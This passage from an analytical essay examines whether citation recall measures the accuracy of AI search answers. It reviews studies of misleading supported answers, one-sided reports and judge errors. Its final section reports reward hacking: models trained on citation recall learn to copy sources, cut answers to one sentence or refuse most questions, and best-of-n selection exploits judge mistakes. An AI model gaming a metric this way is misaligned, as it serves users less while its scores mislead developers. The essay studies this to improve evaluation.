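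The paper also gives two figures for how many users encounter a misleading citation, "up to 96%" in the abstract and "up to 90%" in the introduction, but the study had no users. The detailed results give the share of *answers* with at least one citation that failed any of the three scores. This share ranged from 71.3% for claude-haiku to 96.1% for one of xAI's Grok models, and averaged about 88% across the ten models, so the introduction's 90% doesn't match the results. An answer with a dozen good citations and one to a blog counts toward these figures, so they measure how common flaws are, not how often an answer misleads anyone.

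### Unsuitable sources that are right

The 27.1% cannot be used as an estimate of *e*, the share of supported statements on which the sources are wrong, because a suitability score depends on who publishes a page, and unsuitable publishers are often correct. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the claim in a citation to an unsuitable source may still be true.

One of their examples is the question of why people should avoid exercise after giving blood. Claude-haiku cited a fitness app's blog, which warns of dizziness, fatigue and bruising. The blog got the lowest possible suitability score, but the warning is ordinary medical advice. When asked how much vitamin A is in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, though some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs.

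Reviewers at Evrópuvefur, five social science students with a background in European affairs, saw something similar. They flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web-based answers they checked. They judged 84% of the answers with a flagged source and 92% of the others to be free of invented content, but this difference could be due to chance.

A false claim can also score well. *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 1998 and retracted it in 2010. As a research paper on a medical subject, it would get a 5 for suitability, and an answer that repeated its claims accurately would get a 5 for fidelity.

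Source suitability is still worth measuring, since a health agency is more likely to be right about medicine than a supplement seller. But a suitable source only makes accuracy more likely, so suitability has to be reported as a separate score.

### Whether readers open the sources

One defence of citation recall is that readers can judge the sources for themselves, as Liu and colleagues intended. This protects against false sources only if readers open them, and they usually don't.

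*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only 1% of visits to results pages that had one. On results pages without an overview, users clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. The data are observational, and the questions that produce overviews may differ from those that don't, but no plausible adjustment would raise the 1% enough to suggest that users routinely check cited sources.

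People check references somewhat more in studies of chatbots. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Users were highly satisfied with nearly every system, including one whose references were less accurate.

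Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust in a randomized experiment in March 2024. They recruited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the links came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

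Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it as much as five did. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, but people still trusted answers with random links more than answers with no links. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), where checking meant hovering over the citation number to see the link's address. Those who checked trusted the answers less, perhaps because they saw bad links or because people who already have doubts are more likely to look.

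*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar indifference to whether citations were relevant, in a much larger setting. Visitors to a public website asked questions, compared answers from two unnamed AI systems and cast about 12,000 votes for the better answer. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model classified each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which a positive coefficient means that an answer with more of a feature tends to win. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no clear effect.

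This is a correlation, and users can vote for an answer without believing it. They also preferred longer answers, which may have contained more citations, both relevant and irrelevant. Still, if many voters had been opening the sources, irrelevant citations should have counted against an answer.

Even readers who check a citation may miss the error. They can see when a source doesn't contain the claim, but a false source appears to confirm it. To catch the error, they have to recognize a joke or an unreliable publisher, or already know that the claim is false. Few people could tell that a page was copied from another page or that a journal had withdrawn the paper. Under this defence, readers must therefore do the hard part of a truth check themselves for the errors in *SF*.

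### Restricting the sources

The other defence is to restrict a system to sources that someone has approved. If *e* is close to zero, *SF* is too, so citation recall can't overstate accuracy by much. Anthropic already lets developers restrict its search tool's results to a list of allowed domains.

Asking the model to prefer good sources is much less effective. Einarsson and colleagues gave a Gemini model 287 questions about Iceland and the European Union, once with a list of trusted domains in its instructions and once without. The list raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to only 21%.

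They also measured the drawbacks of strictly limiting the sources. The system answered each of the 287 questions twice, once from the Evrópuvefur archive, which has about 670 relevant articles, and once by searching the web. The reviewers assessed most of the answers.

| | Archive only | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question (%) | 48.5 | 91.5 |
| Factually accurate, among those that answered (%) | 89 | 85 |
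| Publishable with minor edits, among those that answered (%) | 87 | 72 |

In most of the archive's failures, the system replied that it did not have enough information. Reviewers were more willing to publish the answers it did give, but the four-point advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant. The two groups also contain different questions, because the system could answer only those that the archive's articles covered.

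Multiplying the first two rows gives, for every 100 questions, about 43 accurate and 5 inaccurate answers from the archive, and about 78 accurate and 14 inaccurate answers from web search. The operators of a service that the public relies on before a referendum might reasonably prefer the archive's results, but many users would prefer those from web search.

The gap in coverage arose partly because the archive ended in 2013 and many questions were about the debate in 2026. A larger, more recent collection would do better, but someone would have to keep it up to date and decide what belongs in it. Einarsson and colleagues see a risk in having a public body make that choice. A list of approved domains is easier to maintain but lets through old government pages and retracted papers in good journals.

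Citation recall would not show the loss of coverage. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, sentences about the system itself need no citation, so an answer that only says the archive has too little information has no sentences to score. The service could leave half its questions unanswered and still have a recall of 1.

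## When every sentence is supported and the answer still misleads

An answer can leave a reader with a false belief even if the cited pages are right, the judge makes no mistakes and every sentence passes the support check, giving a citation recall of 1. This is because the check usually takes one sentence at a time, while people read the answer as a whole.

An answer whose sentences are all supported can still mislead by dropping a qualifier from a finding, merging facts about different people, putting true sentences in an order that suggests a false story, or leaving out contrary evidence. Whether a judge notices depends partly on how strict the judge is. Here, a strict judge requires the cited page to back everything in the sentence, including how widely and how certainly the claim applies, while a lenient judge requires only that it back the main point. Both check a single sentence against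 only the page it cites, much as ALCE's entailment model does.

### Lost qualifiers

Consider this invented example:

- Source text: "In a 12-week trial, men over 65 with mild insomnia fell asleep nine minutes sooner on the supplement than on a placebo."
- Answer text: "The supplement helps people fall asleep faster."

A strict judge would reject the answer, because the trial covered only older men with mild insomnia. A lenient judge would accept it.

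Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models widen findings in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles, and looked for three changes: a result about the people in a study became a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result moved into the present tense, or a description became a recommendation.

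One trial, for example, found that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving these patients' blood sugar control. The summary omitted the weekly dosing, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

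Of 100 original medical abstracts, 20% contained at least one broad conclusion of these three kinds. Summaries from most of the recent models contained such conclusions much more often, and the rate varied with the wording of the request.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24–39 |
| DeepSeek | 46–87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65–80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76–93 |

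Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made their summaries worse overall, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. In a separate comparison on full medical articles, the odds were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for doctors.

These figures are not error rates, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some of the changes they counted are slight. For example, one model changed "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats among coffee drinkers to "does not significantly increase" them, which many strict judges would accept. They tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so the figures don't cover current models.

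Some scoring schemes give credit to claims that drop a qualifier from their source. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a citation checker that labels a claim "partially supported" when its core is in the source but it omits the source's caveats. The example is a claim that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in the risk of heart disease, based on a source that gives a reduction of "up to 50% in some studies" and adds that results vary. The claim is false, but it would score 0.5 under a rule that gives half credit for partial support. CiteTrace also passed citations that overstated their source.

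A checker can even remove a qualifier before passing the sentence to the judge. Haan's program rewrites "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" as "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". The new claim is easier to compare with the source, but it presents one study's finding as a general fact.

Judges who read only an abstract may miss qualifiers later in the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covers one model and a few journals from a single publisher, but it suggests that a judge like Jeong's, which saw only titles and abstracts, could accept claims that the full paper qualifies.

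Current models still overstate their sources, though they can often recognize the error. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six frontier systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether certain research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted papers, which the systems could not find in their searches. In 43 cases, an answer presented a cited paper as answering or nearly answering the question, and an independent check found that 34 of these claims were wrong. When the systems checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

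A strict check of each citation would therefore probably catch most such exaggerations. But the independent checker was also a language model, and Zyskind measured agreement only between models.

### Merged people

The next kind of error is harder to see from a single sentence:

- Text of page 1: "Nora Lind (chemist) was born in Oslo in 1931."
- Text of page 2: "Nora Lind (novelist) won the national book prize in 1988."
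- Answer text: "Nora Lind was born in Oslo in 1931. Lind won the national book prize in 1988."

The first sentence cites page 1 and the second cites page 2. Both a strict and a lenient judge would accept each sentence if they checked one at a time, but the answer describes a person who doesn't exist.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that models of the time readily combined facts about different people with the same name. They chose 500 names, each shared by several people with Wikipedia pages, gave each model five passages per name, and asked for a biography with citations. One biography of "Dick Hanley" combined a swimmer's birth in 1936 with an American football figure's death in 1970.

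The researchers compared two scores. FActScore splits a text into small factual claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Their own version, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against one person's page. The Lind answer's two claims score 2/2 on FActScore but 1/2 on D-FActScore.

Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models. ChatGPT got 98.3% on the first score and 92.1% on the second, Llama 2 13B got 94.8% and 78.4%, and Tulu 2 13B got 91.9% and 83.2%. Llama ranked above Tulu on the first score but below it on the second. FActScore measures factual accuracy, so checking whether claims are true one at a time has the same weakness as checking whether they are supported.

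The paper's abstract also states that citation recall overestimates the factuality of these biographies. The argument is sound in principle, but the paper's own data don't show an overestimate. An appendix gives citation recalls of only 55% to 73% for the five models tested, and Chiang and Lee acknowledge there that they did not find biographies with high recall and low factuality. For all five models, recall was lower than the automatic D-FActScore, by 14 to 39 points. The size of the gap is uncertain because recall is measured over sentences and D-FActScore over small claims. But missing and misplaced citations evidently lowered recall by more than merging different people into one biography raised it.

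### True sentences in a misleading order

Sentences can also be true of the right people and still tell the wrong story:

- Source text: "The factory closed in March after its main customer went bankrupt, and 300 people lost their jobs. In June the town council raised business taxes."
- Answer text: "The town council raised business taxes. The factory closed, and 300 people lost their jobs."

Most readers would conclude that the tax rise came first and probably caused the closure. Neither judge would catch this by checking one sentence at a time, because the page supports both sentences.

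Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from stories of this kind. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each one, a model listed the events in order, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in which each event followed the last. The amount of shuffling is

shuffle degree = (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (all pairs of events)

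If a story has four events and the new version tells them in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, event 3 wrongly comes before events 1 and 2. Two of the six pairs are out of order, so the shuffle degree is 0.33. Each summary had four false versions with different shuffle degrees, and the less shuffled versions were harder to detect.

The researchers then tested whether automatic scorers rated the true summaries above the false ones. FActScore's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini, the same model that checked FActScore's claims, reached 0.64 when it rated each text as a whole. This was the best result among the existing methods, but still too low to make the ratings reliable.

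Zheng and colleagues also built a scorer, DoveScore, that checks the order of events:

DoveScore = *α* × *S*E × *S*O + (1 − *α*) × *S*D

Here *α* is the share of claims that describe events, *S*E is the share of event claims that are correct, and *S*D is the share of other claims that are correct. *S*O is 1 minus the shuffle degree. Suppose the story above also contains one description, and all five claims are correct. Then *α* is 0.8, *S*O is 0.67 and DoveScore is 0.73 (0.8 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1), while FActScore is 1. DoveScore reached an AUROC of only 0.65, one point better than asking GPT-4o mini about the whole text.

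The researchers tested only small or older models, and current ones may do better. They also deliberately made the false stories from fiction, so the results don't show how often real cited answers mislead in this way.

An answer can put events in the correct order and still suggest a false cause, so checking the order is not enough. If the council had raised taxes in January, an answer could report the tax rise and then the closure, leave out the bankrupt customer, and lead readers to blame the tax.

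### How far context helps

Defenders of the "according to" test can reply that Rashkin and colleagues require the judge to work out each sentence's full meaning from its context. In the Lind answer, the second sentence then means that the Nora Lind who was born in Oslo in 1931 won the prize, which page 2 doesn't support. In the factory answer, a judge who reads the two sentences as a sequence of events would take the second to mean that the factory closed after the tax rise, which the source contradicts.

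The reply is right about both examples, so they are partly failures to apply the test as designed. Many automatic checks, including ALCE's, give the judge no context.

The test has a limit even when a judge applies it properly. The judge's paraphrase must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence, so it can include what the sentence means in context but not everything a reader will conclude from it. The paraphrase therefore leaves out the idea that taxes closed the factory, which linguists would call an implicature, something a speaker suggests without saying.

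*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the same distinction between whether a claim follows from evidence, which depends on the claim's meaning, and whether it misleads, which depends on what people infer from it. The survey adds that splitting a text into separate claims may preserve its truth but lose what it implies. Checking smaller units can therefore make a support check more exact but also make it harder to detect that the answer as a whole is misleading.

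*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) proposes also checking implied claims. A language model would list the inferences readers are likely to draw from a statement, and the statement's score would fall if the evidence didn't support them. For the factory answer, the list should include "the tax rise led to the closure", which a judge could reject. The paper warns that models may produce irrelevant or invented inferences, in which case a careful answer could lose marks for something no reader would conclude.

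The same paper discusses claims of the form "A or B", which follow logically from A alone. If a source lists headaches as a side effect of a drug, a formal checker could verify the sentence "The drug causes headaches or liver failure". The "according to" test does better here, because few people would agree that, according to the source, the drug causes headaches or liver failure.

A correct statement may not undo the impression that other sentences create. In Zyskind's study, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of the 40 new research questions to be unstudied. Only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having already done much of the research.

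Zyskind also had the systems state their judgment at the start of the answer. When all six systems received the same papers, this raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%, because the descriptions of earlier work that followed still made the questions sound partly answered.

### Contrary evidence that is missing

Context is little help when an answer leaves something out, because no sentence in the answer is wrong. Suppose a user asks whether certain tablets relieve knee pain:

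- Text of page 1, which the answer cites: "In our 2019 trial, 60 patients who took the tablets reported less knee pain than 60 who took a placebo."
- Text of page 2, which the answer doesn't cite: "Across 14 trials with 5,200 patients, the tablets had no effect on knee pain."
- Answer text: "In a 2019 trial, patients who took the tablets reported less knee pain than those who took a placebo."

Neither judge would catch this, since neither has any reason to open page 2. A truth check would pass the sentence too, because it describes the result of one trial, and the later trials don't change that result. Citation recall and factual accuracy are therefore both 1. A less cautious answer, claiming simply that the tablets relieve knee pain, would be no more misleading, but a truth check that searched for other evidence could find page 2 and reject the claim.

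The evidence an answer omits may also be on the cited page, where the judge could see it. A support check doesn't test for such omissions, and research on other kinds of text suggests that model judges would be bad at finding them.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They paired a complete note with a copy that had one error and tested whether an LLM judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy lower. Across eight judge designs, the flawed copy scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when the error was a missing fact. Chance would give 50%.

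Their explanation is that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to examine. Neither rewording the instructions nor combining several votes made detection useful. Results improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two methods based on this idea found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes.

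*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar difference in a task with word lists. The researchers removed two correct entries from some lists and added two wrong ones to others, then had three Qwen models review them. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries. The two smaller models found only 10% to 15% of the missing entries. The largest found 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per list when the list was already complete.

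Newer models also struggle to recognize selective presentation in public messages. *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public discourse, tested whether models could identify how a message misled its readers. For omission or selective presentation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.28 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.46 on F1, which combines the share of cases a model found with the share of its identifications that were correct. For inferences the evidence didn't support, they scored 0.57 and 0.58.

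None of these studies tested cited answers. The clinical judges had a fixed transcript to compare with the note. Judging a web answer is harder because the missing evidence could be anywhere.

### DeepTRACE and one-sided answers

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured one kind of omission in cited answers directly. They put 303 questions to nine public search engines and deep research agents and scored the answers on eight measures:

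- One-sided answers are answers to a debate question that lack statements for or against.
- Overconfident answers are one-sided and use strongly confident language.
- Relevant statements are those that help to answer the question.
- Uncited sources appear in the answer's list of sources but not in its citations.
- Unsupported statements are relevant statements that no listed source supports.
- Source necessity is the share of listed sources needed to support everything that the sources can support.
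- Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- Citation thoroughness is the share of all the supporting links between statements and sources that the answer actually cites.

Most of the source and citation measures come from two matrices, each with one row per statement and one column per listed source. In the citation matrix, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the factual-support matrix, a cell is 1 if a judging model classifies the source as supporting the statement. A citation is accurate if its cell is 1 in both. In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven citations and ten supporting links, and four cells are 1 in both matrices. Its citation accuracy is therefore 4/7, or 0.57, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 0.40.

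The support matrix can show that a statement cites the wrong source when another listed source would support it. Strict citation recall counts such a statement as unsupported, while DeepTRACE's "unsupported statements" measure does not. But neither matrix can show that an answer omits contrary evidence, because the rows contain only the answer's statements.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a separate test for one-sided answers, with 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Many of the questions lean one way, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A model sorts the answer's statements into those that agree with the question's slant, those that disagree and those that are neutral. An answer counts as one-sided unless it has at least one statement that agrees and one that disagrees.

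The table shows the main results as of 27 August 2025.

| System | One-sided answers (%) | Unsupported statements (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 141.6 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 34.9 |
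| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 23.9 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 36.7 |

GPT-5's deep research agent had by far the best support and still gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. In the paper's example, the agent was asked "why should we ban bottled water?" and "why should we not ban bottled water?", and each report argued mainly for the position in its question. The report against a ban mentioned, for example, that one university had seen more plastic waste after banning bottled water, because students bought other drinks. In principle, both reports could have a citation recall of 1 and contain no false statements, yet lead to opposite conclusions.

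The test is easy to pass. A report with 60 statements for a ban and one against it would pass, even if the one against was a token sentence such as "Some people find bottled water convenient". So if the labels are right, the percentages in the table understate how often answers were lopsided. Reporting the share of statements on the smaller side, 1/61 in this example, would show the imbalance.

The labels may be wrong, however, and the paper reports no human check of them. The report against a ban opens one section with the argument that a ban would reduce plastic waste, then disputes it. The same report could pass or fail depending on whether the model labels that opening sentence as neutral or as support for a ban. The formula also counts an answer as one-sided if all its statements are neutral.

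The researchers checked the judge behind the factual-support matrix against two human annotators on 100 verdicts and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate agreement. If the judge and the annotators each found support in half of the cases, that correlation would mean that they agreed on 81 of the 100. This matters for the support and citation columns but not for the one-sided column, which doesn't depend on the sources.

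Some of the other figures look doubtful. Perplexity's reports had about six citations each, of which 58% were accurate, but 97.5% of their relevant statements supposedly had no support from any listed source. Both percentages can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the model classed as irrelevant. The Gemini reports averaged 24 statements, about three of them relevant, whereas Du and colleagues counted well over a hundred supported statement–page pairs in a typical Gemini report. The two studies used different questions, but the automated browser scripts that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used to collect the answers may also have captured only part of some reports. An incomplete report is more likely to lack one side, so the high figures for Gemini and Copilot are less reliable than the 54.7% for GPT-5, whose reports were much longer.

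### When leaving something out is a fault

Every answer leaves out most of what is known, so omission alone isn't a fault. Professional fact-checkers consider whether the missing details matter. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rates a claim "half true" if it is partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context, according to *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025). *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. One of its examples is a headline that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which left out that the government would provide them.

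A useful test of whether an omission misleads is whether a reader who learned the missing fact would change their answer to the question they asked. This works better than asking whether the omission was intentional, because intention is hard to establish for an AI system and makes no difference to what the reader believes. The 14 further trials of the knee tablets clearly meet this test, unlike the name of the hospital that ran the 2019 trial.

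Whether a one-sided answer misleads also depends on what the user asked for. Someone preparing for a debate may want only the arguments for a ban on bottled water. An answer that begins "The main arguments for a ban are" gives them that and makes clear that it covers only one side. An answer that uses the same evidence to conclude that bottled water should be banned also needed to address the arguments against a ban. DeepTRACE counts both answers as one-sided, which is too harsh on the first.

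Including both sides does not always improve an answer. If nearly all the good evidence supports one side, giving both equal space suggests a disagreement that hardly exists. The DeepTRACE test mostly avoids this problem because its ProCon questions were chosen because people dispute them, but requiring both sides would be a poor rule for questions such as whether vaccines cause autism.

Evaluators can give judges a way to report selective evidence. The instructions in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) include a separate verdict, "conflicting", for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression they give. The paper reports that language-model judges use such verdicts too rarely.

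Agreeing on which facts are important is also difficult. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of details in medical consultations without detailed guidance, the models' agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. An evaluator could write a similar rubric for cited answers by listing, for each question, the facts that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Checking answers against this list would measure coverage, but whoever writes the list needs to know the subject well.

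## What happens when systems are optimised for citation recall

Developers also use citation recall to choose between candidate answers and to train models. The score can be much less informative about answers that a program has picked or shaped to raise it than about ordinary answers. Recall goes up when a model keeps more closely to its sources, but also when it copies them, avoids saying anything that is hard to support, or writes sentences that the judge wrongly accepts. Optimisation tends to encourage whichever of these is easiest.

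### Copying the source

Gao and colleagues tried the simplest trick on their own benchmark, ALCE, which was to copy the top retrieved passage word for word and cite it. No model wrote an answer. They also tried copying only the passage's first two sentences. The table shows the results on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions.

| Answer | Citation recall | Expected short answers found (%) | Fluency |
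|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing from five passages | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Whole top passage | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| First two sentences of it | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

(The missing point or so of recall is presumably the entailment model's error, since a text always supports itself.)

The trick could be detected only by using both of the other measures, fluency and coverage of expected answers. The whole passage contained nearly as many expected answers as ChatGPT's text, but it was unnaturally long and so scored badly on fluency, which is measured by comparison with human answers. The two sentences were as fluent as ChatGPT's text but contained less than half as many expected answers. On ELI5, the set of questions that need longer explanations, the top passage covered 3.0% of the expected claims, compared with 12.0% for ChatGPT.

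Neither measure tests whether the copied sentences are true. A sentence copied from Wikipedia is about as reliable as Wikipedia, so these answers may well have been more accurate than ChatGPT's, but they left out most of what the user needed. If every system copied, all would score close to 1, and recall would no longer distinguish a good answer from a useless one.

Commercial systems have copied text from their sources even though there is no sign that their developers were trying to raise a score. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, crowd workers rated answers least useful when they came from the systems with the most precise citations. The correlation between the systems' average citation precision and average usefulness rating was −0.96.

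| System | Citation precision (%) | Overlap with the cited text (BLEU) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 28.6 | 4.62 |

BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, had a correlation of 0.80 with precision. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the correlation. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. It cited them accurately but didn't answer the question.

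The correlation is between usefulness and citation precision, not recall, and it is based on four systems whose usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 on a five-point scale. For recall, the same published averages give a correlation of about −0.53. Without YouChat, which often cited nothing, it is +0.96. The copying explanation is plausible, but four averages can't show that high recall makes answers less useful.

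### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can raise citation recall without changing the model. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall. They then asked people to judge a random sample.

| Measure | ASQA, before | ASQA, after | ELI5, before | ELI5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recall, sample | 75.3 | 83.9 | 52.8 | 63.0 |
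| Human recall, same sample | 74.7 | 79.3 | 50.8 | 59.7 |
| Automatic recall, all questions | 73.6 | 84.8 | 51.1 | 69.3 |
| Expected answers or claims found, all questions (%) | 40.4 | 40.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

On ASQA, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by 4.6, so only about half of the automatic improvement appeared in the human score. On ELI5, nearly nine-tenths of it did.

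The rest comes from the judge's errors. Suppose that four answers all have a true recall of 0.60, but the judge's mistakes give them scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.80. Choosing the last one raises the reported score to 0.80, although its true recall is still 0.60. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can largely cancel out over many unselected answers, but they no longer do so when a program keeps the answers that the judge scored too high.

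Even the real part of the gain was in support, and the share of expected content hardly changed. *Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) reports the same for GPT-4o on ELI5, where choosing among four answers raised citation recall from 53.1 to 68.2 while the share of expected claims went from 20.3% to 19.4%. Its comparisons on the other two question sets are less useful, because the scores it lists for GPT-4o without selection are identical to those Gao and colleagues published for the older GPT-4. So when one model answers the same question several times, recall is a poor guide to which answer contains more of what it should. Neither study measured whether the chosen answers on ASQA and ELI5 had fewer false statements. On QAMPARI, where questions ask for lists, both reported the share of listed answers that were correct. Gao and colleagues found a rise from 20.8% to 21.4%, but selection had barely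 raised recall there either (from 20.5 to 21.2). Li and Ng's rise from 25.0% to 30.9% is hard to interpret, because the starting figure is one of those that match the older GPT-4's.

### Training on the share of supported sentences

Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. The clearest evidence on this comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained small open models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which works as follows:

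1. The model reads a question and its retrieved passages and writes eight answers.
2. A checking model estimates, for each sentence, the probability that the passages support it. A sentence passes at 0.5 or above.
3. Each answer's reward is the share of its sentences that pass.
4. A program subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
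5. The training step makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

If four answers had rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, their advantages would be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The model would learn to write more like the first and less like the last.

This reward is slightly different from citation recall, because the checker compares a sentence with all the retrieved passages and not just the cited ones. Copying raises both, provided the model cites the passage it copies. Let *s*c be the share of copied sentences that pass, *s*a the share of the model's own sentences that pass, and *ρ* the share of sentences that are copied. Then

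reward = *s*a + *ρ* × (*s*c − *s*a)

In one collection of answers, human annotators found no support for 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied. At these rates, a model that copies a fifth of its sentences would get a reward of 0.90, and one that copies four-fifths would get 0.96, even though its own writing is no more reliable.

The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on ASQA. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it based on the question alone, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

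| Training | Reward | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Expected answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

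With only the citation recall reward, almost every sentence passed the checker, but the answers shrank to about one short sentence, mostly copied. The obvious remedies led to other shortcuts. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the model declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions, and its refusals evidently passed the checker.

The fall from 45.5% to 27.6% in the last column is a fall in coverage. A 14-word answer has little room for several expected answers, though everything in it may be true. The experiment shows that answers scoring 98.9 can be much worse than answers scoring 87.1, but not that training made the model less accurate. Pham and colleagues measured correctness separately from the reward, but they didn't measure the share of statements that were true.

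The paper's own remedy is to reward a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. The program also compares each sentence with all the others written for that question, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from being in a good answer. Across four models and five question sets, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. On ASQA, the share of expected answers that the models gave stayed within a point of the original models' share. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 250 questions and found no support for 24.8% of sentences, down from 33.2%.

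However, the new method averaged 90.6 on the original reward, lower than the 92.7 for ordinary training with the drift penalty. Two judging models still preferred the new method's answers in about 56% of comparisons, so ranking the two by the share of supported sentences would have favoured the method whose answers the judges liked less. A drawback of the new method is that the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain an answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

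The definition of support in a judge's instructions can encourage copying. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, defines "fully supported" in its judge's instructions as meaning that the statement and the source are "almost identical". A judge taking this literally would reject the reply that George Harrison was 25, which follows from his date of birth, and accept a copied sentence that doesn't answer the question.

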